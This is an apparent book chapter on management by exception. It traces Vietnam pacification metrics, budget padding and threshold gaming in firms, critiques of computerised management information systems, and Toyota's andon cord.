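By late 1966 McNamara wanted better figures on pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. The existing reports were so unreliable that a village could change category because of an "administrative reevaluation". McNamara asked the CIA to design a replacement, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began operating in January 1967.

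American advisers in more than 250 districts graded each hamlet every month on eighteen indicators of security and development, from E (worst) to A (best), and computers combined the grades into an overall rating. The average adviser covered 37 hamlets and so had to give 666 grades a month. Many advisers spoke no Vietnamese and depended on interpreters and local officials. Hamlet chiefs who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans had good reason to be careful about what they told advisers.

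Advisers had little to gain from lowering a hamlet's grade. One lieutenant arrived soon after the enemy had destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, so he lowered the security grades of his hamlets. Several colonels summoned him to explain himself. Another officer, after a similar experience, said that it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. A falling grade was the kind of exception that a superior needed to see, and the colonels were right to ask about it. But advisers learned to avoid the questions by leaving the grades alone, so a deteriorating hamlet could still be treated as routine.

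After a briefing on the system in May 1967, Westmoreland noted in his journal that reports had again been distorted on the optimistic side. MACV nevertheless gave the ratings to the press before confirming their accuracy, and it reported steady gains in A-rated hamlets from May to October.

The worksheet recorded officials, clinics, economic activity and enemy attacks, but had no grade for villagers' support for the government, which pacification was meant to win. Robert Komer, who ran the program, described pacification as essentially a process of converting people to the government's side, and he knew this was difficult to quantify. When CBS surveyed South Vietnamese people about their lives in March 1967, 48% said things were worse than a year earlier.

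In Kinnard's survey, 75% of the generals said that the system had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise. Komer also defended it, arguing that its purpose was management and not just progress reporting. An official could at least use a hamlet's grade to decide where to look, though the system was far less suitable as a national score.

### Accurate figures and the right figures

Even without false reporting, MACV could have used these figures to calculate the enemy's losses but not to tell whether it was winning. The Systems Analysis office found that the enemy lost large numbers of men only when it chose to stand and fight. A fall in the body count might therefore mean that the enemy was weak, that it was resting, or that American units were doing badly.

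An operation could fail even when its body count was high and accurate. In early 1966 the 1st Cavalry Division reported killing 1,342 of the enemy in 41 days in Binh Dinh province. The fighting also destroyed fifteen hamlets, and the Viet Cong returned when the division left. Lieutenant General Victor Krulak of the Marine Corps warned McNamara that killing the enemy could do more harm than good if it devastated friendly areas.

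Some officers proposed indicators closer to what the war was meant to achieve. Robert Osborn, an Army major who had served in Quang Nai province, told a symposium in 1966 that a villager's warning to soldiers about mines on the road was a sign of success, and the lack of one a sign of failure. The villager had no career reason to distort this indicator. But such signs were scattered and slow to change, and an officer on a one-year tour could not easily claim credit for them.

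The two problems need different remedies. Independent counts and penalties for overstatement would reduce false reports, but they would not fix a measure that leaves out the purpose of the work, and might even make people trust it more. Askonas mainly blames headquarters for lacking a strategy that officers could use to decide which of more than 180 measures mattered, and for using a measure as a target. He argues that inaccuracy and the choice of measure were not the main faults there, because MACV knew the count's limits and did need to fight large enemy units. His argument is convincing for the fighting against large units but weaker for the villages, where the missing information was about what people wanted.

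### The McNamara fallacy

The public opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described what people now call the McNamara fallacy, or quantitative fallacy. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, attributes the passage to a 1972 study, "Corporate Priorities", while Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* dates a version to an article of 1971. Yankelovich set out four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure.
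2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not important.
4. Say that it does not exist.

He called the last step suicide. In the version Stimpunks quotes, he was describing what happens when people apply "the McNamara discipline" too literally, so he was criticizing the method's users and not necessarily McNamara.

The first two steps fit McNamara well. He advised MACV to measure everything it could, and the hamlet grades gave numbers to things that nobody knew how to measure. The last two steps do not fit what he told President Lyndon Johnson in private. In December 1965 he agreed with Johnson that military victory was not certain. In September 1966 he reported that progress in pacification had been "negligible", while MACV's military statistics were favorable. That autumn he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon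 and no sign that the enemy's morale was about to break, and in July 1967 he was skeptical of the military's requests to expand the war. His analysts produced some of the best evidence against the body count.

The military also had its own reasons for using the figures. Westmoreland's strategy of attrition required a count, and many officers had learned in earlier wars that killing the enemy led to victory. William DePuy, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division, called the body count a gruesome way of accounting but saw no other way to keep track. Daddis therefore rejects the idea that McNamara imposed a single statistic on a reluctant Army.

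McNamara still bears part of the responsibility. He kept pressing MACV for signs of progress that he could present to the White House and the public, which gave officers a reason to produce them. He shared his doubts with the President, but the division he visited in October 1966 heard only that its count was too low.

Daddis's main criticism is that MACV collected too much and analyzed too little, which is almost the opposite of relying on one number. The hamlet system alone generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month. By late 1967, staff officers were showing Westmoreland 65 charts in a single progress briefing. The briefing officer recalled that no senior general showed more interest in one indicator than in another. Taylor had wanted an assistant to go through the reports first and mark the exceptions. MACV set up an office for systems analysis in 1967, but according to Daddis it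 did little to help the command understand the war's trends.

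## 1952 to the 2000s: how subordinates pad budgets and game thresholds

Officers in Vietnam changed their reports once they learned which figures brought questions from above. Chris Argyris, an American organizational theorist, had described a milder version of this in factories in *The Impact of Budgets on People* (1952), based on interviews with supervisors and budget staff. Budget staff earned credit by finding faults in the factory and reporting them to higher management, so their success meant failure for some foreman. Supervisors complained that the budget reports gave results but no reasons. Many saw budgets as a way to pressure them, and they banded together against that pressure.

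One defense was budgetary slack, room that a subordinate builds into a budget to make it easy to meet. *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack* (Ito, 2015) traces the concept in accounting to Argyris's study. Serious research on it began in the late 1960s. *The impact of people on budgets* (Schiff and Lewin, 1970, reprinted 2019) argued that managers can best reach their personal goals with a slack budget and will therefore bargain for one. Schiff and Lewin estimated that slack could make up 20 to 25% of a division's budgeted operating expenses, though they had studied only a handful of divisions.

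In Mohamed Onsi's 1973 sample, 80% of middle managers said that they bargained for slack, and top managers said they had at least a rough idea of how much there was, according to Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*. People rarely admit to something their superiors might punish, but the top managers' answers suggest that padding was an open secret, which may explain why so many middle managers admitted to it. The size of the padding is much less certain because, as Ito found, researchers still have no agreed way to measure it.

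Researchers also disagree about whether subordinates pad more when they help to set the budget. According to *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, Onsi found less slack where managers took part, but a 1978 study could not reproduce his result, and others found the effect only in certain circumstances. Participation gives subordinates a chance to pad, but it also lets their superiors learn about the work. The question has long been open. Batt (2025), in *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals*, reviewed 59 studies from 2003 to 2023 and found that participation and slack were still among the three main themes, with weak links to practitioners' problems.

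### A padded budget with a 5% threshold

Suppose that a job should cost 100 and that the subordinate negotiates a budget of 112. The superior sees only variances of more than 5%, so the highest cost that goes unreported is

112 × 1.05 = 117.6.

An overrun of up to 17.6% is therefore invisible from above, more than three times what the 5% rule appears to allow.

| Actual cost | Compared with the expected cost of 100 | Compared with the budget of 112 | Reported? |
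|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | −10.7% | Yes |
| 108 | +8% | −3.6% | No |
| 117 | +17% | +4.5% | No |
| 119 | +19% | +6.3% | Yes |

Tightening the threshold does little to reduce the hidden overrun, which could still reach 14.2% with a 2% threshold and 12% with a threshold of zero. Halving the padding to 6 points while keeping the 5% threshold would reduce the maximum to 11.3%.

In the first row, as under any loose standard, a job done properly counts as an exception, and the superior may respond by cutting next year's budget to 100. The subordinate has to spend at least 106.4 to stay off the exception list and keep the slack, so he is rewarded for wasting 6.4.

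A subordinate who pads a budget need not hide the surplus if the superior ignores savings, which seems to be common. For *The Motivational Impact of Management-by-Exception in a Budgetary Context* (Brownell, 1982), 122 managers from three American companies, chosen by top management rather than at random, answered questions about how their superiors used budgets. On average, they said that unfavorable variances received more attention than favorable ones about 81% of the time. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), they put the chance that a superior would discuss an unfavorable variance with them at 0.77, compared with 0.49 for a favorable one. Under such superiors, a padded budget could often produce a favorable variance without anyone asking why.

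### Other ways to stay inside the limits

Padding changes the standard. Subordinates can also leave the standard alone and change the figure that somebody will compare with it.

Subordinates can move a cost to another account. In 2001 and early 2002, staff at the American telephone company WorldCom moved about $3.8 billion of the fees it paid to use other networks from operating expenses to capital accounts. This and other entries let the company report these fees at about 42% of revenue when the true share was often above 50%. Anyone who watched the ratio for deviations would have found none. The company's internal auditors discovered the entries by examining the capital spending itself. In this case senior executives directed the fraud, and the board and investors saw only normal figures.

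Subordinates can move costs or sales to another period. The economist Michael Jensen described managers at a heavy-equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to a warehouse in the Netherlands and completed them there, at considerable expense, so that they could record the sales before a deadline. According to Chicago Booth's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog*, managers with money left over spent 44% more in the four weeks before their budgets were reset. The advertising they bought brought in 62% less revenue than projects the same managers had led earlier in the year. An annual total that matched the budget would show neither the surplus nor the rush to spend it.

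Subordinates can stay under a threshold by splitting one item into several. In 2001, the U.S. General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that two Navy units in San Diego had divided purchases to keep each below $2,500, the limit for buying on a government card without competing offers. A $6,000 order, for example, could be split into three orders of $2,000.

Subordinates can also hold back good results. The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop in 1944 and 1945, and published an account of it in 1952. Other workers warned him never to turn in more than $1.25 worth of piecework an hour, because the time-study men would cut the price of the job. On easy jobs, the men reached that amount early and then loafed. Taylor's machinists had done the same at Midvale. Taylor thought stopwatches and piece rates would end the practice,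 but it continued in Roy's shop, which used both.

### Strict and flexible superiors

In a 1972 study of managers responsible for costs, Anthony Hopwood examined whether manipulation depends on the superior's style of supervision. He distinguished three styles, which a summary on the Management And Accounting Web describes. "Budget-constrained" superiors accepted no excuse for missing the budget, "profit-conscious" superiors cared about the budget but accepted reasonable explanations, and "non-accounting" superiors gave budgets little weight. Subordinates of budget-constrained superiors reported more tension and worse relations with superiors and colleagues, and they manipulated the figures more.

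In 1978 David Otley repeated much of the study with managers who were responsible for profits. He found that the strict style did not have the same ill effects, and that managers under it came closer to their budgets. Brownell (1980), in *The Role of Accounting Data in Performance Evaluation*, reviews Otley's two explanations, that a profit target may motivate managers more than a cost target, and that the units worked in different environments. Budget results alone cannot show whether managers who came closer to their budgets performed better, negotiated easier budgets, or adjusted their figures.

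Brownell suspected that heavy reliance on budgets would not harm performance if managers had a large part in setting them. He found support for this among 48 managers of a Californian manufacturer, but weaker support in a survey of 122 managers. In the survey, managers with little say in the budget were less motivated the more one-sidedly their superior focused on bad variances (a correlation of −0.23), while managers with more say showed no such relationship. Brownell called the results "generally disappointing". The direction of cause is also uncertain in all these studies, since a department's poor performance may make its superior strict.

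The profit-conscious style takes more of the superior's attention than the strict one, because someone has to hear the explanation for a variance and know the work well enough to judge it. A simple threshold was supposed to save that labor.

### Results that bunch at a threshold

Gaming can show up in the overall distribution of figures even when each figure looks normal. If people adjust results that narrowly miss a threshold, too many results will fall just inside it and too few just outside.

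In 1985, Paul Healy looked for this kind of behavior in the bonus plans of 94 large American companies. The plans paid nothing below a certain profit, and some had an upper limit. He found that managers tended to choose accounting methods that raised reported profit when it was between the limits. When it was above the upper limit, or too far below the lower one to reach it, they tended to shift profit to a later year. Researchers in the 1990s found similar behavior at the upper limit but did not confirm his result at the lower one.

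David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev studied zero profit, a threshold that can matter even when no bonus plan specifies it. In 1997 they reported that unusually few American companies had small losses and unusually many had small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44% of companies that would have reported a small loss managed their earnings to show a small profit. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton (2005) objected that much of this pattern could come from the way researchers scaled profits and chose their samples, so the percentages are uncertain.

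The evidence from English ambulances is more direct because inspectors looked at the records. The government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and published ratings that depended on the target. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) reports that inspectors found a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Honest records showed the number of calls falling fairly smoothly as response times grew longer, while dishonest ones showed a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. Reported performance also improved sharply once the ratings depended on the target, and part of that improvement was probably real.

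A superior can use the same test. In the workshop with 200 jobs a day and a normal scatter of 5%, an honest record of twenty working days would contain about 128 jobs that ran 8 to 10% over standard and 58 that ran 10 to 12% over. If the record contains 170 and 16, somebody has probably been understating the times of slow jobs. The exception report would list 42 fewer exceptions, which would look like an improvement. To see the bunching just below 10%, the superior also needs the records of the jobs that weren't reported as exceptions.

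### When it pays to investigate

Agency theory, the branch of economics about people who act on behalf of others, offers a defense of superiors who investigate only bad results. Suppose a careful subordinate gets a good result 80% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, and an investigation always reveals whether the subordinate was careful. A careless subordinate then has a 50% chance of being caught whether the superior investigates every bad result or every good one. But if the threat of being caught makes everybody careful, the superior has to investigate only 20% of results when checking the bad ones, compared with 80% when checking the good ones.

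Stanley Baiman and Joel Demski gave a different reason for investigating poor results in 1980, as Brownell explains. Risk-averse subordinates dislike investigations because the outcome is uncertain, so the prospect of one acts as a penalty and they work harder to avoid poor results. For subordinates who enjoy risk, an investigation is a kind of reward, so the superior should investigate good results instead. Baiman and Demski thought that middle managers were more likely than top managers to be risk-averse, and that investigating only poor results was probably the most common system in practice. Ronald Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (1986) examined the conditions for such policies.

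In models of this kind, the subordinate can usually choose how hard to work but cannot alter the result that triggers the investigation. The ambulance services could alter it. People who can do this and know the threshold in advance also know exactly how far they need to move a figure. At 10.5% over standard, a worker who hides one percentage point avoids questions. At 5% over, he gains nothing by hiding costs, and at 30% over, he probably can't hide enough.

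### Random checks and pay without a jump

One remedy is to make some checks unpredictable. Let g be what a person gains by hiding a problem, F what he loses if a check reveals it, and p the chance of a check. Hiding doesn't pay if

p × F > g.

Under a threshold alone, the probability of discovery, p, is zero for every job reported within it, so no penalty can deter false reports of that kind. Suppose hiding a slow job in the workshop is worth $20 to the worker and discovery would cost him $400. The superior then has to check at least 5% of the 188 jobs that nobody reported as exceptions, or nine or ten a day. At twenty minutes each, these checks take about three hours, in addition to the four hours already spent on the twelve exceptions. If a check reveals only half of the false records, the rate must double, and the total rises to about ten hours, more than the superior's working day.

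Random checks also let the superior estimate the number of missed exceptions, which an exception report cannot show. If four of the 188 unreported jobs have a hidden fault, nine or ten checks a day will find about one every five days, and the superior can estimate the total from that rate.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed theoretically in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that when people report their own results, the best audits are random, and a person whose report turns out to be truthful should be rewarded. Bevan and Hood also suggested making assessments less predictable. But people who do not know how their superiors will judge them may think the system unfair, and a check that punishes honest mistakes would give them more reason to hide things.

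In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), Jensen argued that companies teach managers to lie when they base bonuses on budget targets. He proposed a bonus that rises in a straight line with performance, with no floor, ceiling or jump. Suppose a manager receives $20,000 if profit reaches $1 million and nothing otherwise. At $990,000, moving $10,000 of profit forward from next year is worth $20,000 to him. If he instead receives 2% of profit, moving the same $10,000 forward earns him $200 this year and loses him $200 next year. He also gains nothing by negotiating a low budget, because his bonus no longer depends on it.

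*予算スラックと日本的予算管理* ("Budgetary slack and Japanese budget control"; 李, 松木 and 福田, 2012) reports interviews at four Japanese companies that fit his argument. Pay depended only loosely on meeting the budget, and managers described their targets as too ambitious to leave room for slack. At one company, branch managers proposed budgets so high that the head office had to lower them. The researchers chose companies they had access to and relied on managers' own accounts of whether they padded their budgets. Frequent meetings, long-term employment and a president who asked sharp questions may also have discouraged padding. The company with the ambitious branch managers based bonuses on growth over the previous year, which removes the reason to pad a budget but gives managers a new reason to hold back results in a very good year.

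Jensen's plan leaves a manager's income more exposed to luck, which risk-averse people dislike. It also removes only the jump in pay, so a manager whose results go to the head office only when they cross a threshold may still distort them to avoid questions, as Hopwood's subordinates and the advisers in Vietnam did without any bonus formula.

### The case for some slack

Richard Cyert and James March defended slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that spare resources stabilize an organization because it can absorb gains in good years and draw on the reserve in bad ones. March and Simon had already suggested that slack could fund innovation. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, tested part of this theory on car manufacturers and their suppliers and found that better or worse conditions had little practical effect on whether slack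 grew or shrank. A company's previous slack was a much better predictor. His measures covered all of a company's spare resources, so they provide little evidence about padding in particular budgets, but they cast doubt on the idea that slack grows in good years and shrinks in bad ones.

Companies also seem to allow easy budgets on purpose. In *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, Merchant and Manzoni studied 54 profit centers, units whose managers answer for profit, in 12 corporations. Most had targets they could expect to meet eight or nine years out of ten, although most textbooks recommended targets that managers would miss more than half the time. The textbooks overlooked how easy targets help management by exception. A head office with 20 such units would see about three misses a year instead of ten or more, and each miss would be a stronger sign of trouble.

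Schatzberg and Stevens tested whether subordinates work harder when their managers allow them budget slack. In their experiment, 96 business students worked in pairs as a producer and a manager. The producer proposed a production budget openly and chose high or low effort in private. High effort raised expected output from 6 units to 8, but every outcome was either 4 or 10 units, so the manager could never infer the effort from one result. When managers had the power to reject a budget, slack fell by about half. Managers who allowed more slack received more effort on average, especially when the pairs stayed together. This raised the managers' expected pay without lowering the producers'. The students played for small sums over a few hours, so the result may not carry over to a division and its head office, but it is a reason to be wary of removing all visible slack when effort is hard to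 see.

The producers' slack was visible because both players had learned what output to expect by taking each role in turn. A superior who knows the budget of 112 contains 12 points of padding can leave that padding to the subordinate as a reserve and still judge the work against 100, but one who has lost track of what the job should cost will think 117 is normal.

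## 1960s to the 1990s: computerized exception reports and their critics

Comparing every job with its standard took much clerical labor, and Harrison had proposed comparing only each worker's daily totals, partly to reduce that labor. A computer could make the comparison for every transaction. According to the historian Thomas Haigh, the business machines of the 1950s had room in their fast memory for a simple program, some totals, and the one record they were processing, and they repeated the same operations on each record. That was enough for an exception report, since the program needs only a job's actual time, its standard and the threshold. If a company has 30,000 transactions a day and 1% of them cross the threshold, the manager receives 300 lines instead of 30,000, or six pages instead of 600 at 50 lines a page.

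### One system for every manager

In a 1957 survey, half of the firms with 5,000 or more office workers had a computer worth at least $1 million. The most common administrative use was payroll. According to Haigh, staff experts in forms and office procedures, who called themselves "systems men", wanted a grander purpose for the computer. From 1959 they promoted the management information system (MIS), a single computer system that would tie together all of a company's records and give every manager the information he needed.

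Promoters of business computing talked a great deal about the computer's ability to pick out the important items from large amounts of routine data, often calling this "management by exception". Computer salesmen liked the idea because the benefits would appear in the overall performance of management, where nobody could measure them. This was useful to them because a McKinsey study had found that two-thirds of large companies were failing to save money with their computers. But a computer can report a missed target only if managers have set one, and the new machines did not make setting targets any easier.

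In 1964 Lester Bittel published a 320-page handbook, *Management by Exception: Systematizing and Simplifying the Managerial Job*. In a definition that Brownell quotes, he promised that the manager would be "spared the task of reviewing performance where things are going well". That is possible only if somebody already knows where things are going well. Brownell took the definition as an example of the bias toward bad news that the managers in his survey reported.

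He expected this bias to discourage subordinates but found little support for this in the survey. The correlation between a superior's focus on bad variances and a manager's motivation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. There was a hint of the effect in how likely managers thought they were to receive nine rewards, such as those for meeting the budget. For eight of the nine, managers whose superiors focused on bad variances tended to think the reward less likely. But only one of the eight correlations was significant on its own, and all nine came from the same people.

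### Ackoff's five assumptions

Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that most of the new systems had disappointed and some had failed outright. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), he blamed five assumptions that their designers commonly made.

One assumption Ackoff disputed was that managers mainly lack relevant information. He agreed that they lacked some, but thought they suffered more from too much irrelevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulate among managers. A designer who shares his view concentrates on filtering and condensing information rather than building a bigger store of data.

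Ackoff tested condensing in a small experiment. He and his colleagues had experts choose four good and four poor articles from his field. Professional writers then cut each article to two-thirds and one-third of its length by removing words, and also wrote an abstract of it. Graduate students took exams that the articles' authors had set. For the good articles, students who read the one-third version did about as well as those who read the full text, but those who read only the abstract did worse. For the poor articles, students who read only the abstract did best. Two students read each version of each article, apparently about sixteen students altogether, and Ackoff said the sample was too small for general conclusions. Exception reports also condense differently, because they omit whole items and not just surplus words.

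Designers also assumed that a manager needs the information he wants. Ackoff replied that the less people understand something, the more variables they ask for. In one oil company, marketing managers named almost seventy variables that might affect sales at a new service station, and researchers added about half as many again. About thirty-five were statistically significant. Another team then predicted sales better with a single variable, the flow of traffic past the station. The team later explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping.

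Ackoff argued that managers may decide badly even with the right information. His example was the chance that two people in a group of 25 share a birthday, which is about 57% but which most people guess badly. He wanted managers to have decision rules for such problems, or feedback on their past decisions so that they could learn from their mistakes.

Ackoff used the example of a department store to argue against more communication between departments. The sales manager set prices and asked for enough stock to meet the highest likely demand, because running out would hurt his results. The purchasing manager, whose results depended on fast turnover, knew this and bought only the expected amount. If expected demand is always five-sixths of the highest likely demand, the sales manager asks for 120 units and learns that he will get 100. He raises the price until 100 is the highest likely demand,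 and the purchasing manager then buys 83. After ten rounds, the store is buying about 19 units. The store prevented this by forbidding the two departments to communicate. Ackoff admitted that his version was a caricature, but it shows why better information cannot fix performance measures that set people against each other.

The assumption most relevant to management by exception was that a manager does not need to understand how his system works. The chairman of a medium-sized company asked Ackoff whether a division should replace its $2 million computerized production and inventory control system with new equipment that would cost several times as much. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty parts that had been overstocked when the system was installed, and plotted the stock of the first one from old daily reports. The computer had reordered the part whenever it reached its maximum stock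 level. The designer said that Ackoff had, by luck, found one of the system's few errors. But the same error affected more than half the parts on the list, because the program confused the maximum stock with the reorder point, the level at which the company should buy more.

Ackoff then asked about parts that workers used only in pairs, such as matching nuts and bolts. For more than half of the pairs, the recorded withdrawals differed greatly. By his rough calculation, the system was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, so in just over a year the extra cost equaled the price of the equipment.

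An exception report that compared stock with the permitted maximum would probably have missed the problem, because the reordering kept these parts close to that maximum. The error was in the rule the computer followed, and Ackoff found it in the ordinary daily records. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) similarly criticized companies for building these systems to correct deviations from a standard and not to question the standard.

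Ackoff wrote that the managers could have asked his simple questions but felt incompetent to do so, and that they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control. He concluded that no company should install such a system until its managers can evaluate it, because otherwise the system will control them. Haigh counts Ackoff among those who thought executives could not properly understand information and should rely on experts. That fits Ackoff's remarks about probability, but the inventory case supports training managers to challenge the experts. The case is the strongest evidence in Ackoff's article, though it is one consultant's account of an unnamed company.

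### Dearden and the total system

John Dearden, an expert on financial controls, attacked the MIS on different grounds in a series of *Harvard Business Review* articles from 1964 to 1972. According to Haigh's summary, Dearden denied that any general set of principles connected the different kinds of information managers use. He accepted that one system could usefully link production, distribution and ordering across a company, as accounting and personnel systems already did in their own fields. But he argued that finance and marketing needed different information, and that a specialist in "information systems" had no special knowledge of either. He thought a company with poor financial controls should hire better financial managers.

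Companies' experience at the time mostly supported him. In a 1966 survey of 33 manufacturers, all were working on objectives for an eventual total system, but none seriously planned to connect its separate programs in the near future. Haigh found no record that any major company built a complete system in the 1960s or 1970s. Companies usually added long statistical printouts to their existing programs and called the result an MIS. The programs also depended on one another's files, so a small change to one could disable the rest.

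In the 1990s companies did install very large systems that integrated finance, sales and logistics, which Haigh regards as a continuation of the old plan. So Dearden's skepticism about integration was partly a judgment about the technology of his day. His point about managers was more durable, because recording sales and inventory in the same system doesn't determine which of the records a marketing director should see.

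### Mintzberg with a stopwatch

Neither side in this argument had much evidence about what managers did all day. Henry Mintzberg, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended a conference there on how computers would affect managers. In *The Manager's Job*, he recalls that the participants talked in circles for two days because they had no framework for describing managerial work. He decided to observe some managers with a stopwatch, as Taylor had observed factory workers.

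Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each, at a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology firm and a maker of consumer goods. He finished the dissertation in 1968 and published it as a book in 1973. According to *The Manager's Job*, Knowt's study notes on his 1975 article, half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes and 10% lasted more than an hour. They arranged 93% of their verbal contacts ad hoc and spent 1% of their time on open-ended tours of observation. Managers preferred talking to reading, and favored current, specific and non-routine matters, according to Thinkers50's *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

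Mintzberg thought that managers valued gossip and hearsay because it reached them early. If two of a factory's best toolmakers are looking at houses in another city, the plant manager may hear about it at lunch. The problem won't appear in an exception report until jobs run late, after the toolmakers have left. It would be hard to include the rumor in the report, because there is no standard to compare it with.

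A week with each of five executives is a small sample, and it shows what managers do, not what works best. The executives may have preferred talk because the written reports of the 1960s were late and badly designed. A replication with four top managers, *Mintzberg was Right!*, supported his findings in all important respects, but its sample was no larger. Greiner, Leitch and Barnes (1970) provide stronger support for the importance of judgment in *Putting judgment back into decisions*, a study of managers in a large organization. They found that well-informed managers relied more on qualitative than quantitative criteria to appraise performance, even when they had the figures and used them. Managers who used more subjective evidence also agreed with one another more than those who relied heavily on numbers. This is surprising if figures are supposed to settle disputes, though the managers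 could still have agreed on the wrong answer.

### What an exception looks like without the normal

A superior who sees only exceptions may misread them even when every line is accurate. Suppose that the workshop with 200 jobs a day has a milling section and a grinding section, and that all twelve of the day's exceptions are late jobs:

| | Milling | Grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Late jobs on the exception report | 9 | 3 |
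| All jobs that day | 180 | 20 |
| Share of jobs that were late | 5% | 15% |

If the pattern continues day after day, the superior will probably investigate milling, which produces three-quarters of the exceptions, even though a job in grinding is three times as likely to be late. To notice this, the superior would need information about the 188 jobs they never see.

Printing the number of jobs next to the number of exceptions solves the problem here because the designer of the report knew that the section mattered. But suppose eight of the twelve late jobs used steel from a new supplier. That is suspicious if a tenth of all jobs used that steel, but not if two-thirds did. The superior might want the same comparison for a new worker, a worn cutter or the last hour of the shift, and a report cannot include every comparison in advance. Somebody who knows the shop already has a rough idea of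 most of these proportions.

Ackoff's question about nuts and bolts was of this kind. Each withdrawal looked normal by itself, and the records seemed wrong only to someone who knew that the two parts went together.

Mintzberg's findings suggest that conversation only partly fills the gap left by exception reports. The executives he studied got early warnings from conversations, but those conversations were also selective if they mostly concerned current, non-routine matters. The executives spent almost no time watching ordinary work.

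### Tests and redesigns

Researchers were slow to test which kind of report led to better decisions. *Research in Management Information Systems* summarized experiments done at Minnesota from 1970 to 1975. It noted that, nearly two decades after the systems men began promoting the MIS, very little effort had gone into finding out how the structure of information affects decisions. The Minnesota researchers varied how they gave participants information and measured the effect on their decisions.

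Montazemi, Conrath and Higgins later tested how well a computer could pick the exceptions. Their system, described in *Exception Reporting Information System for Ill-Structured Decision Problems*, combined quality control methods with cognitive mapping, which charts a person's beliefs about cause and effect. In a trial with ten managers who had to evaluate their subordinates' performance, it detected over 97% of the exceptions and never flagged performance that was as expected. The result is impressive for a small test and suggests that a manager's knowledge of the work can improve the filter. But a filter based on a manager's beliefs may also miss what the manager overlooks, and the test did not compare the managers' decisions with those they would have made from full reports.

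Ackoff did not want to abolish exception reports either. He thought an extensive system of them was necessary, because a computer should also answer questions that nobody had asked. In a design that one company was partly using, managers set policy each month for about two hundred marketing areas, and a computer model of each area forecast the result. When an area's performance differed from the forecast by more than chance would explain, the operations researchers looked for the cause. If the cause was permanent, they corrected the model. The design therefore used exceptions to check the standard as well as the subordinates' performance. It also required a staff of researchers and managers willing to spend time on the models, which is more than most exception reports require.

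John Rockart directed an information systems research center at MIT. In his method of critical success factors, an executive names the few things that must go right for the business to succeed, then finds measures for them. EDP Analyzer (1979) describes a company president who tried it. The information he had used to run a $10 million company was not adequate for a $100 million one, and other people kept sending him what they thought he needed. The method partly answers Ackoff's objection to asking managers what they want, because it begins with the business and not with a list of reports. It still depends on the executive's understanding of the business, so his list will omit any danger he has not thought of.

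By the 1980s, researchers were using the term "executive information systems" for programs that helped top managers directly. These typically let a user see the figures behind a summary total. If a cost total hid a large saving on price and a large waste of material, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 units, an executive could see both. In the workshop, a superior could look up how many jobs each section had done. This improved on the printed exception report because people at the top could see the routine flow without having to read stacks of paper reports.

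The executive still had to decide to look, and he had no reason to when a total was close to standard. He could also see only what had been recorded. If the clerks had entered the wrong number of bolts, even the lowest level of the system would contain the error.

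## 1950s to the 2010s: Toyota's stop cord and managers who go to see the work

An executive using a 1980s computer system could see the figures that made up a total, but only if somebody had recorded them. The Japanese carmaker Toyota developed two practices that depend much less on records. Its assembly-line workers call for help as soon as they notice something wrong, and its managers go to the factory floor to watch ordinary work.

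### From the loom to the assembly line

In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose son later founded the car company, built a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota still describes its production system in these terms, explaining that people need to respond only when something is abnormal, so nobody has to watch the equipment. This is management by exception in which the machine or the worker signals the exception.

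Ford had a stop cord before Toyota did. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) cites a 1931 book by Edwin Norwood on Ford's River Rouge complex, where any worker could stop the conveyor by pulling an overhead cord. Pulling it also lit a numbered lamp in a control room, and a mechanic set out if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota installed its first signal lamp, or *andon*, on an engine machining line, probably in 1957. Its executives had studied River Rouge in 1950, but there is no proof that they copied the cord.

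The Detroit News' *Big three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* describes how Dwayne Crowder pulled the cord at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, because a patch covered some holes in a Camry's gearshift frame and he could not plug in the clips that hold the wiring. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains what normally happens next, following a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. An alarm sounds and a yellow light comes on, but the line keeps moving. The team leader, a first-level supervisor, hurries to the station. If the two of them solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the light returns to green. If they don't, the line stops at a fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle.

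After a worker pulls the cord, the team leader usually has between 5 and 30 seconds to arrive and help fix the problem before the line stops at the end of the cycle. If each car spends 60 seconds at a station and the worker pulls the cord after 35, the leader has 25 seconds. Stopping at the end of the cycle lets the other workers finish their tasks. The stop affects only one segment of the line at first, because small stocks of cars between segments, no more than about ten minutes' worth in total, keep the next segment supplied.

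### A call for help compared with a monthly report

| | Monthly variance report | Toyota's stop cord |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the exception? | A clerk who compares figures | The worker who notices the problem |
| What counts as an exception? | A cost that differs from its standard | Anything that seems wrong, even a suspicion |
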